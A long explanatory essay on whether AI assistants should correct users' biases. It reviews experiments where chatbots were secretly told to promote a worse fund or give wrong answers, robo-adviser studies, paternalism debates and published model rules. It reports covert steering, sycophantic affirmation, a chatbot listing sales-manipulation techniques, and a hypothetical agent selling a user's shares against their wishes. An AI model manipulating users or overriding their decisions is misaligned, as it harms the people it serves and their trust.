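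Three preregistered studies from MIT had better comparison groups. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits*, Ross, So and Lo (2026) had people rate ten statements about money from −100 (strongly disagree) to 100 (strongly agree), without telling them that all ten were common misconceptions, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts markets. Each person then discussed the statement they had rated highest with a version of GPT-4o whose prompt contained finance professors' reasons for rejecting it. Afterwards, they rated the statement again.

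The second study assigned people at random to four groups and analyzed 721 of them.

| What people did | Change in agreement, relative to the last group | Share whose agreement rose by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot told to correct the belief | −49 points | 8% |
| Talked to a chatbot told only to discuss it | +2 points (not significant) | 28% |
| Wrote down their own reasons for the belief | +1 point (not significant) | 20% |
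| Defined financial terms | – | 11% |

A chatbot without instructions to correct people was therefore no better than an unrelated task on average, and it strengthened the misconception in more people. When the researchers asked GPT-4o five times for its own view of each statement, it agreed on average with several of the misconceptions. In *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI*, Zaino reports that So also blames the tendency of standard chatbots to agree with their users.

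Ross and colleagues excluded 24% of the first group but at most 5% of any other group, partly because only the first group had to send at least three relevant messages. Similar unequal exclusions produced a misleading result in the research on intuitive generosity. Here they can't explain much of the effect, which would still be about 37 points if none of the excluded participants had changed their minds. In the third study, the correction worked less well when the chatbot's arguments were too simple for the person.

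In the first study, which analyzed data from 239 people, the change in belief persisted among those who came back ten days later. But the researchers measured only what people said they believed, not what they did with their money.

People in the first study also discussed a neutral statement, one with no correct answer. Agreement fell about 30 points more for misconceptions than for neutral statements, but the gap was smaller for beliefs that people had held equally strongly. The study's regression implies that a belief that started at 60 ended at about 17 if it was a misconception and 28 if it was neutral. Part of both drops would have happened without the chatbot, because a statement chosen for its high rating tends to get a lower one the next time. Still, the chatbot may also have weakened opinions that were not mistakes. None of the three studies tested a chatbot that tried to correct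 a true belief.

The standard of correctness came from the finance literature and the professors. That is reasonable for a claim about hidden fees, but less so for choices that depend on what someone wants. A simulation described by Stanford Graduate School of Business also used economists' recommendations as the standard. Virtual people who followed the advice of ChatGPT 5.2 or Gemini 3 Flash spent less during their working years and built up larger reserves. Few real people do this, which could mean they are making a mistake or would rather have the money sooner.

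### A fund that is worse in every case

Researchers can avoid disputes about what people want by offering a dominated option, which leaves the chooser worse off than the alternative whatever happens. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) did this with two invented index funds in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*.

Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods and first decided how many units, x, to invest each time. Then they saw the two funds' fees. Fund A took 2 units from each contribution and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from each contribution and 3% of the final value. Both funds tracked the same index, so the final value was

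(x − fee per contribution) × (1 − percentage fee) × growth of the index

The growth term is the same for both funds, so only the first two terms matter. For someone investing 50 units, A is better, because these terms come to 48 × 0.91 = 43.68 with A and 44 × 0.97 = 42.68 with B. For someone investing 100, B is better, with 91.18 against 89.18 for A. A is better up to 66 units and B from 67 upwards, whether the index rises or falls, so a cautious investor and a bold one investing the same amount should make the same choice.

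Most everyday choices have no clear standard for what counts as an error. Keeping the falling shares, for example, turns out better than selling if the price recovers and worse if it keeps falling. Even in this experiment, one decision lacked a clear standard. Someone who invested 30 units instead of 100 might have misunderstood the odds or disliked risk, and the researchers did not classify either amount as an error.

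The experiment ran online in April and May 2026, with a final sample of 3,700 participants. Of these, 300 chose a fund without advice. Another 600 had to consult a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had randomly instructed to promote either A or B without telling the investors. A further 600 used the same chatbot but learned that it came from their bank, and that another participant, playing the bank, could earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice. The last main group of 600 investors chatted with other participants, who earned £2.50 if the investor picked the fund they were promoting. The researchers also ran a smaller test with 200 people who said they worked as financial advisers.

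| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 87.2% | 34.4% |
| Chatbot from the investor's bank | 90.0% | 35.2% |
| Another participant | 80.1% | 48.8% |
| Professional adviser | 82.2% | 38.4% |

Without advice, 63.7% of investors chose the better fund. The chatbot raised that share by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. Telling investors about the bank's interest made no significant difference. GPT-5 mini picked the better fund in 99% of 1,000 tests when the researchers asked it to, so the bad advice did not come from an inability to do the arithmetic.

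The chatbot moved choices more than the other participants did. Its advantage over the professionals was smaller, and for the worse fund it could have been due to chance. Most investors sent only one or two messages, so its influence can't have come from long conversations. The researchers had GPT-5 mini rate each conversation's persuasiveness from 1 to 9, and the chatbots averaged 6.2 compared with 4.7 for people. But GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice, so it may have favored its own style.

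The investors also had little reason to check the advice. Under the experiment's payment formula, choosing the worse fund cost someone who invested 100 units only about 6 pence on average. People might resist bad advice more when choosing a pension, although real fees are harder to compare.

### Harm to people who were already right

Greubel and colleagues report results separately for people who invested small and large amounts, which shows how the advice affected a group that was choosing well without it. The figures below are for the chatbot with no connection to a bank. The last column gives the share of the time the chatbot would have to promote the better fund for the group to do as well as it did without advice.

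| Amount invested | No advice | Chatbot promoted the better fund | Chatbot promoted the worse fund | Accuracy needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66 or less | 28.1% | 74.4% | 15.8% | 21% |
| 67 or more | 87.7% | 95.0% | 48.4% | 84% |
| Everyone | 63.7% | 87.2% | 34.4% | 55% |

If the chatbot promoted the better fund 75% of the time, the share of all investors choosing well would rise from about 64% to 74%, but the share among people who invested larger amounts would fall from about 88% to 83%. Researchers who reported only the average would miss this decline, and the chatbot's developer could report a success.

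Without advice, about 72% of the small investors and 88% of the large ones chose the fund with the lower percentage fee. Many people in both groups may have followed the same rule of thumb, picking the lower percentage, which was right for large amounts and wrong for small ones. The large investors may therefore not have understood the fees any better. The chatbot helped small investors, but its bad advice led large investors to abandon a rule that worked for them.

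### Accepting wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied what people do when an assistant is wrong. In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 participants solved seven problems like the bat-and-ball problem and could choose to consult an assistant based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short explanation. These problems have definite answers, and researchers have reproduced the tempting errors many times, so the results don't depend on a disputed bias.

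The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. Those without an assistant got 45.8% of the problems right. Those with one got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on just over half of the problems, and when they consulted it and it was wrong, they gave its answer about 80% of the time. People with the assistant were more confident in their answers overall (77% against 65%), although it was wrong about half the time.

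Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with little scrutiny. The 80% figure overstates how often that happened, because many people would have given the assistant's wrong answer without help. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5% measures the harm better. If wrong advice never helped anyone, it prevented about three in ten of the correct answers people would have given by themselves.

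Following an assistant can also be sensible if it is usually right. Even this assistant, which was wrong half the time, left people slightly more accurate overall (about 51% compared with 46%). They rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones, and a wrong answer did less damage when they would have made the same mistake anyway.

A 30-second limit in the second experiment made people less accurate but did not clearly change how well they told good advice from bad. In the third experiment, half or slightly more of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. But they solved only 45.5% of the problems on which the assistant was set to be wrong, compared with 64.2% when they had no assistant. This kind of feedback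 is also rarely available. For example, a user who gets bad advice about a pension may not find out for decades.

Researchers had studied the same problem in older machines as automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence of it in aviation, medical diagnosis and other tasks. In one randomized experiment, 2,784 people checked data labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct its errors when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favorably. The size of the bias varied with the task, the interface and how accountable people were for the result. Evidence about long-term effects is scarce, although one study found that clinicians became worse at detecting tumors by themselves a few months after AI support was introduced.

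Automation bias leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems that the machine did not point out. An assistant that interrupts only when it detects a bias could cause the second kind of error, because users may take its silence to mean that a choice is sound.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes research on remedies for over-reliance. Asking people to decide before they see a recommendation reduces it. Explanations can increase it, but they help when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. Checking a proposed price for the ball in the bat-and-ball problem takes one addition, whereas checking a recommended portfolio may take as much work as building one.

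### When there is no right answer

AI advice had no clear effect in a November 2026 experiment on charitable giving. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, entered people in a lottery for £97 and had them decide how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation. Some first talked to ChatGPT-5.5, some talked to another participant, and some received no advice. The final sample was 572 people, including the human advisers. Average donations were £25.80 after advice from ChatGPT, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was significant. But the results don't show that ChatGPT's effect was negligible, because it could have cut donations by about £10 compared with no advice.

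ChatGPT had no instruction to push donations up or down. It affirmed what people planned to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model directly how to divide the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 tests. But in conversations it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers did. A developer therefore can't learn how a model will advise people just by asking what it would choose.

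Participants rated ChatGPT as much more rational and trustworthy than the human advisers, even though it didn't measurably change their decisions. High ratings are also a poor guide to whether advice helps. In trials with 2,500 people, *Biased AI Improves Human Decision-Making But Reduces Trust* found that politically partisan assistants improved people's evaluation of information more than neutral ones did, but people gave the partisan assistants too little credit. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues (2025) in which people reported following an AI system's advice on health, careers and relationships after 20-minute conversations. According to the title of the 2025 paper, the advice "does not improve their well-being". *Tailored to you* also describes an experiment in which people often rejected moral advice when the AI system justified it badly.

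An AI system can also influence a choice without recommending anything. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports a test in which 70 people read either product reviews or AI summaries of them. They said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. The researchers chose summaries that greatly changed the tone of the review, so the gap would be smaller for typical summaries.

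### Automated advice in real accounts

The best field evidence comes from robo-advisers, programs that recommend investments and often carry out the trades. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) studied one that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. The program used a version of mean-variance optimization, which often fails to beat dividing money equally among assets. Clients could carry out all its recommended trades with one click.

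The brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool. The researchers compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who were called the same day but didn't answer. This is better than comparing all users with all non-users, but clients weren't randomly assigned to use the tool, and those who agreed to try it may already have been planning to change their portfolios.

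After using the tool, clients showed less of the disposition effect, one of the better-supported biases. They were also less prone to buying stocks that had just risen and to trading mainly their best and worst performers. These biases weakened whether or not a client's portfolio had been well diversified. Their financial results varied more. Clients who had held fewer than five stocks ended up with more diversified, less volatile portfolios and better returns. Those who had held more than ten traded more, and so paid more in fees, but their average performance did not improve even though their biases had weakened.

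Some of the reduction in bias may also have been automatic, because clients were carrying out trades that a program had chosen. *Beyond Performance* provides some evidence that investors learn from such tools. After adopting a robo-adviser, they held more diversified portfolios and showed fewer biases in the accounts they still managed themselves. Because investors chose whether to adopt it, those who did may have already differed from those who didn't. To reduce this problem, the researchers used differences in who had seen the robo-adviser's advertising. This method works only if seeing the advertising was otherwise unrelated to how people invest.

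Gaudeul and Giannetti's *Fostering the adoption of robo-advisors* reports a three-week trading experiment that came closer to testing overrides. Participants traded freely in the first week. In the second, algorithms meant to counter the disposition effect either blocked trades or made trades themselves, and participants could overrule some versions. In the third week, participants could choose whether to keep this help, and only a minority did. Those with the worst results were the least likely to accept it, so a correction that people can decline may not reach those who need it most. But poor results over three weeks can also come from bad luck, and some of the people who refused may have had no bias to correct.

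## When an assistant should correct, ask or leave a choice alone

Even a designer who could detect every bias would have to decide what the assistant should do about each one. Legal scholars, economists and philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about when governments should protect people from their own mistakes, and some of them now apply the same arguments to AI. They disagree about how much intervention a mistake justifies and whether an outsider can identify one.

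### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who wrote *Nudge* (2008) with Richard Thaler, is the best-known advocate of using AI to offset biases. In *Brave New World?* (2024), he defines a choice engine as a tool, usually online, that uses information about people and their preferences to recommend what they should choose. A buyer might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs under three pounds and runs for eight hours. The engine could also try to counter a bias, for example by pointing out that a car costing $800 more would save $8,000 over ten years.

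Sunstein's *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* evaluates a nudge by whether it makes people better off "as judged by themselves". He would usually leave them free to reject it, though he accepts some mandates, such as seatbelt laws. *Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) connects this to John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who defended free choice partly because people know their own circumstances better than officials do. Sunstein argues that a personalized engine can supply missing information and offset biases while respecting that freedom.

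His case for personalization begins with studies in which the average hid large differences between people. On average, households were willing to pay for reports on their energy use, but some would have paid not to receive them. In a large sample, the average person would have paid about $1 to avoid graphic warnings on sugary drinks. Calorie labels seemed to influence people with good self-control more than people without it, so they may have missed the people they were meant for. These findings are a strong argument against treating everyone alike, but they support targeted help only if software can tell who needs it.

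Sunstein's main example shows how hard it can be to tell whether a choice is a mistake. Present bias means giving too much weight to immediate costs and benefits, and one study he cites found that car buyers treated $1.00 of future fuel costs like 16 to 39 cents on the purchase price. But other studies found that buyers respond strongly to gasoline prices, and that telling people more about fuel economy didn't change which cars they bought. Under President Obama, the US Department of Transportation projected $633 billion in benefits from fuel economy standards, including $529 billion that drivers would save. Those savings justify a mandate only if buyers were wrong to pass them up. The Environmental Protection Agency later wrote that it couldn't show which failures were operating in the market, and an assistant advising one buyer would have far less evidence than the agency did.

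Sunstein also warns that choice engines may be crude, have biases of their own or serve the seller. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a guide to exploiting people's biases to sell them an expensive car. ChatGPT listed ten techniques, including anchoring, framing and loss aversion, along with some remarks about ethics. He wants consumer protection law to cover such uses.

### Whether a rational self lies beneath the biases

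Making people better off by their own judgment is hard when that judgment changes with the wording of the question. Behavioral welfare economists try to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. They commonly estimate what a person would choose without biases and treat that choice as the person's true preference.

Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden objected in 2016 that this method imagines a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They saw no psychological evidence that such an agent exists. Suppose a cafeteria customer wants whichever food is at the front of the counter, cake or fruit. Unlimited powers of reasoning might not help, because finding nearby food more tempting isn't an error of logic. Sugden would rather judge a market or a policy by whether it gives people the opportunity to get what they want, even if their wants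 change.

B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious method in 2009. Roughly, it ranks one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, under any condition that counts as relevant. Many people's answers to the disease problem depend on the wording, so the method would not rank their options. An assistant could borrow the idea by describing a choice both ways. If the user picks the same option each time, the wording isn't driving the choice. A switch would show that the preference is unstable, but not which answer the assistant should act on.

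Sunstein conceded to Sugden in 2018 that his own test gives no single answer when people would be content with more than one outcome, or when the nudge itself changes what they want. But he sees many simpler cases, in which a nudge works like a GPS device and helps people reach a destination they have already chosen. Sugden's objection is most persuasive for tastes, such as a taste for cake or a willingness to gamble. It has little force against revealing a hidden fee, since most people who missed the fee would agree that they had made a mistake.

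### What a corrector would need to know

Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue that planners lack the knowledge to correct people well. A planner would need to know people's true preferences, how strong each bias is, what people already do to control it, how the biases interact and how all of this varies from person to person. Someone who knows they overspend may already leave their credit card at home, so an assistant that also cut their budget would be correcting the same problem twice.

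Correcting one bias, even accurately, can make a decision worse if another bias was offsetting it. Suppose a user is offered a bet on a fair coin flip that wins $15 or loses $10. The user gives losses double weight and overestimates the chance of winning at 60%, so the bet seems worth 0.6 × 15 − 0.4 × 20, or $1, and the user accepts. That is a good decision by expected value, since the bet is worth $2.50. If an assistant corrects only the overconfidence, the bet seems worth 0.5 × 15 − 0.5 × 20, or −$2.50, and the user turns it down.

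In *The Storrs Lectures*, Sunstein (2013) accepted that official paternalism can ignore differences between people, discourage learning, serve private interests and repeat ordinary people's errors. He replied that these objections are too abstract to settle particular cases, because their force depends on facts that vary. AI changes some of those facts. An assistant with a year of someone's purchase records could estimate that person's spending habits much better than an official could. But those records don't show whether the person considers the habits a problem, just as repeatedly refusing a bet doesn't show whether refusing is a mistake.

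### Losing practice, or gaining skill

A different objection applies even if a choice engine's advice is excellent. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a response to *Liberal AI*, argues that the engine's greatest danger is "that it works". Mill thought that people develop judgment by using it, as they develop muscles. Someone who accepts a recommended car gets a good car but doesn't practice weighing features against each other. After ten years of accepting recommendations, they can still reject one but may no longer be able to judge when they should.

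The essay also points out that the engine has to decide what counts as a bias. As users follow its advice, their preferences may move toward its recommendations. The growing agreement would look like evidence that the engine had identified their preferences correctly, even if its advice had changed them.

The essay cites a 2025 study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues as evidence of lost practice. High-school students who used ChatGPT scored 48% higher on practice problems but 17% lower on a later exam taken without it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm. The loss therefore depends on how the assistant helps, and probably also on the task. People buy a car only every few years, so they get little practice anyway. Losing practice is a more serious worry for decisions people make every week, such as how to spend their money and time.

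Sunstein replies that people also choose whether to decide for themselves, and that respecting them includes respecting a wish to delegate. This is a good answer for a user who finds pension funds boring and knowingly hands over the decision. It is weaker for someone who began by asking for occasional advice and gradually stopped deciding, because that person never chose to delegate.

Ralph Hertwig and Till Grüne-Yanoff prefer what they call boosts, which teach people skills they can use on their own. A boost needs the learner's cooperation. Its effect should last after the teaching ends, whereas the effect of a default usually disappears once the default is gone. The training that helped gynecologists interpret mammogram results was a boost. In the Dominican Republic, Alejandro Drexler, Greg Fischer and Antoinette Schoar found that teaching small-business owners simple rules of thumb improved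 their bookkeeping, while a standard accounting course had no significant effect.

But teaching has a mixed record. A 2014 meta-analysis by Daniel Fernandes, John Lynch and Richard Netemeyer found that financial education explained only 0.1% of the variation in people's financial behavior, and that its effects faded with time. Tim Kaiser and colleagues later combined 76 randomized experiments and found clearer benefits. Teaching also takes time that a user who just wants a hotel may not want to spend. Sunstein adds that boosts are hard to tell apart from informative nudges. An assistant could add a short explanation to its answer that the user can choose to skip.

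### Six responses and an illustrative rule

Choice engines can be mildly or highly paternalistic. Sunstein's moderate versions use information, "are you sure" questions and extra clicks to make some options harder to select, and his strongest versions forbid those options. An assistant has a similar range of responses, listed here from weakest to strongest for the owner whose shares have fallen from $50 to $30.

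| Response | Example | What the owner must do to keep the shares |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | A note that selling at a loss may lower this year's tax bill | Nothing |
| Ask | A question about the owner's reason for holding | Answer or ignore it |
| Warn | A message that people often hold on to avoid accepting a loss | Read it and carry on |
| Set a default | A sale scheduled for Friday unless the owner cancels | Cancel in time |
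| Refuse | No help with buying more of the same shares | Nothing, but buy any more elsewhere |
| Override | A sale despite an instruction to hold | Buy the shares back |

The order is only approximate. An alarming warning can put more pressure on someone than a default that is easy to cancel, and refusing to help has little effect if the person can easily use another broker.

A simple rule can help match the response to the assistant's confidence. It is an illustration, not an established formula, and the numbers that follow are invented. Correct a choice only if

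p × benefit > (1 − p) × harm + cost to autonomy and learning

Here p is the chance that the choice is a mistake, the benefit is what the user gains if it is, and the harm is what the user loses if it isn't. For the shares, p is the product of three probabilities: that the bias is real (say 0.9), that it explains this owner's choice if it is real (0.5), and that the choice is then an error by the owner's own standard (0.6). That gives 0.27, so the choice is probably not a mistake, even though each of the three probabilities is at least 0.5.

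If correcting a mistake brings a $100 benefit and reversing a sound choice does $100 of harm, overriding the owner gains $27 and loses $73 on average. The net result is a $46 loss, before counting any loss of autonomy. Overriding is justified only if the benefit is more than 2.7 times the harm.

A question can still be worthwhile because it doesn't change every choice. Suppose it leads 30% of mistaken owners and 5% of those who were right to change their minds, and takes $2 worth of each owner's time. The average gain is 0.27 × 0.30 × $100 − 0.73 × 0.05 × $100 − $2 = $2.45.

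| Response | Mistaken choices changed | Sound choices changed | Cost to the user | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral question | 30% | 5% | $2 | +$2.45 |
| Strong warning | 60% | 30% | $2 | −$7.70 |
| Override | 100% | 100% | $10 | −$56.00 |

The warning corrects twice as many mistakes as the question but does more harm, because it also leads many people to abandon sound choices. With p at 0.27 and equal stakes, a response has to change mistaken choices at least 2.7 times as often as sound ones to avoid doing net harm. Real interventions may not be that selective. Calorie labels seem to have more effect on the people who need them less, and the chatbot that corrected financial misconceptions may also have weakened opinions that weren't mistakes.

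Sometimes even a question isn't worth asking. If an assistant suspects that ten minutes of comparing hotels has drained its user's willpower, the chance that the effect is real might be 0.1 instead of 0.9. That lowers p to 0.03, and asking the same question would lose about $6 on average, so the assistant should book the hotel without asking.

An arithmetic slip is very different. Suppose a user asks an assistant to split a $120 restaurant bill equally among four people and request $40 from each. The correct share is $30, so all three probabilities are close to 1, and pointing out the error is clearly right. The assistant still shouldn't silently change the amount, because the user may have meant to add a tip. A user who is present can settle the question in seconds, so overriding has an advantage only when waiting for an answer would cause significant harm.

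### The best grounds for stepping in

Some philosophers and lawyers think Sunstein is too cautious. Sarah Conly, for example, argues that it is odd to insist on freedom of choice when people's errors seriously damage their lives and compulsion would do more good than harm. Her argument would not justify overriding the owner of the shares, because it depends on knowing that the person is making an error. But an assistant can sometimes be much more confident that someone is making one.

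Users sometimes report a self-control problem. Someone who regrets gambling late at night might ask an assistant to block betting sites after 10 p.m. All three probabilities could then be about 0.9, which makes p about 0.73 and turns the average loss of $46 from overriding into a gain of $46, before accounting for the loss of autonomy. That loss is also smaller, because the user asked for the block. Some people accept such restrictions. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin (2006) had a Philippine bank offer randomly chosen customers an account that locked up their savings until a date or an amount they had picked, and 28 percent opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among everyone offered the account than in the comparison group.

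It is harder to know what to do when a gambler who set up a block demands access at midnight. Sunstein notes that calling someone present-biased assumes they are the same person now and later, so that neglecting their later self is a mistake. Sugden would ask why the self who made the plan should take priority over the self who wants to break it. The assistant doesn't have to settle this if the user decides in advance how to cancel the block, for instance by asking twice, a day apart.

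An assistant has a stronger case for stepping in when it suspects fraud, because fraud usually involves a false belief about facts rather than an unusual preference. A person who sends $5,000 to someone posing as their bank wants the money to be safe, so stopping the payment serves their own goal. The assistant may still be wrong about the recipient, which is a reason to pause the payment instead of canceling it. Since October 2024, British law has let banks delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate.

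An irreversible loss can justify a delay even if it is unlikely. Suppose deleting a folder of photos would cost the user $1,000 if it was a mistake, while waiting a day would cost $1 if it wasn't. If the chance of a mistake is 5%, a delay prevents an average loss of $50 and costs about 95 cents on average. An assistant could abuse this reasoning by imagining a disaster big enough to justify almost any delay. The reasoning is safest when the loss is concrete, the delay is short and the user can end it. It doesn't generally justify overriding the user's choice, and an override may itself be hard to undo. For example, if the assistant sells a user's shares at $30 and the price jumps to $45, the user can't buy them back for $30.

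### Leaving a choice alone also has effects

Sunstein replies to people who oppose all nudging that some influence is unavoidable, because "no website lacks a design". An assistant that lists hotels has to put one of them first. An employer either enrolls new workers in a pension plan or leaves them out until they sign up, and many workers will stay wherever they start.

Cary Frydman and Antonio Rangel (2014) found in a laboratory experiment that making a stock's purchase price less prominent reduced the disposition effect by about a quarter. A brokerage has to decide how prominently to show that price, and its decision will influence some customers whether or not anyone intends it to.

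Sunstein is right that no design is neutral, but that doesn't mean every design should try to correct biases. The assistant could sort the hotels in an order the user has asked for, such as by price, and say what the order is. A default is also easier to defend if the user can predict it and change it. Some small influence is unavoidable, since the assistant has to list one of the hotels first. That doesn't justify a large influence it could avoid, such as overriding the user's decision by canceling an expensive hotel they've booked.

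### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

Companies that build assistants have published the most direct answers. OpenAI's public rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition), told them to push back politely on requests that seemed to go against a user's best interests, but to respect the user's final decision. If a user might have made a mistake, such as leaving out the word "not", the model was supposed to ask before doing anything with serious consequences. It also had to prefer easily reversed actions, and it was never to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda.

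The clearest restriction, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) date to September 2025, applied to agents that act for the user. An agent had to stay within a scope agreed with the user, which covered matters such as the tasks it could pursue and how much it could spend, even if going further seemed to be in the user's best interest. Users and developers could approve a wider scope, but they could not switch the rule off. An agent told to hold the falling shares could therefore argue for selling them but not sell them.

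OpenAI published a reorganized edition of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, after smaller updates in December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models taking more consequential actions need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Human agency is one of the new edition's five main values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, which is close to what Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff want. A new subsection explains how a model should use conversations and memories to judge what a user prefers.

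In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in hard cases. Deciding whether to treat a user's caution about losses as an error is one such hard case.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, tells Claude to respect people's decisions about their own lives, including ones it would not make, and treats paternalism and moralizing as disrespectful. If a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude should generally favor that person's autonomy over their welfare. Claude may voice concerns but may not influence people by exploiting their psychological weaknesses or biases. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider users' long-term well-being and to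 encourage only the kinds of reliance they would endorse on reflection.

Both companies thus favor informing and asking over overriding, but neither explains in its rules how to tell a bias from a preference. Anthropic appeals to what users would endorse on reflection, which raises Sugden's problem again because reflection may not produce one stable answer. In the 2025 edition of its rules, OpenAI told models to assume, when instructions were ambiguous, that users have goals and preferences like those of an average, reasonable person. That assumption works for booking a flight but not for loss aversion, since about half of American adults may be loss tolerant.

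Broad instructions leave the most room for disagreement. Suppose the owner of the shares had told the agent only to manage the account sensibly. An agent that classed holding as a bias could then sell the shares without breaking the 2025 rule, because selling would be within the agreed scope. The sale might still override the owner's wishes, depending on why the owner had kept the shares, and the agent could have found that out by asking.
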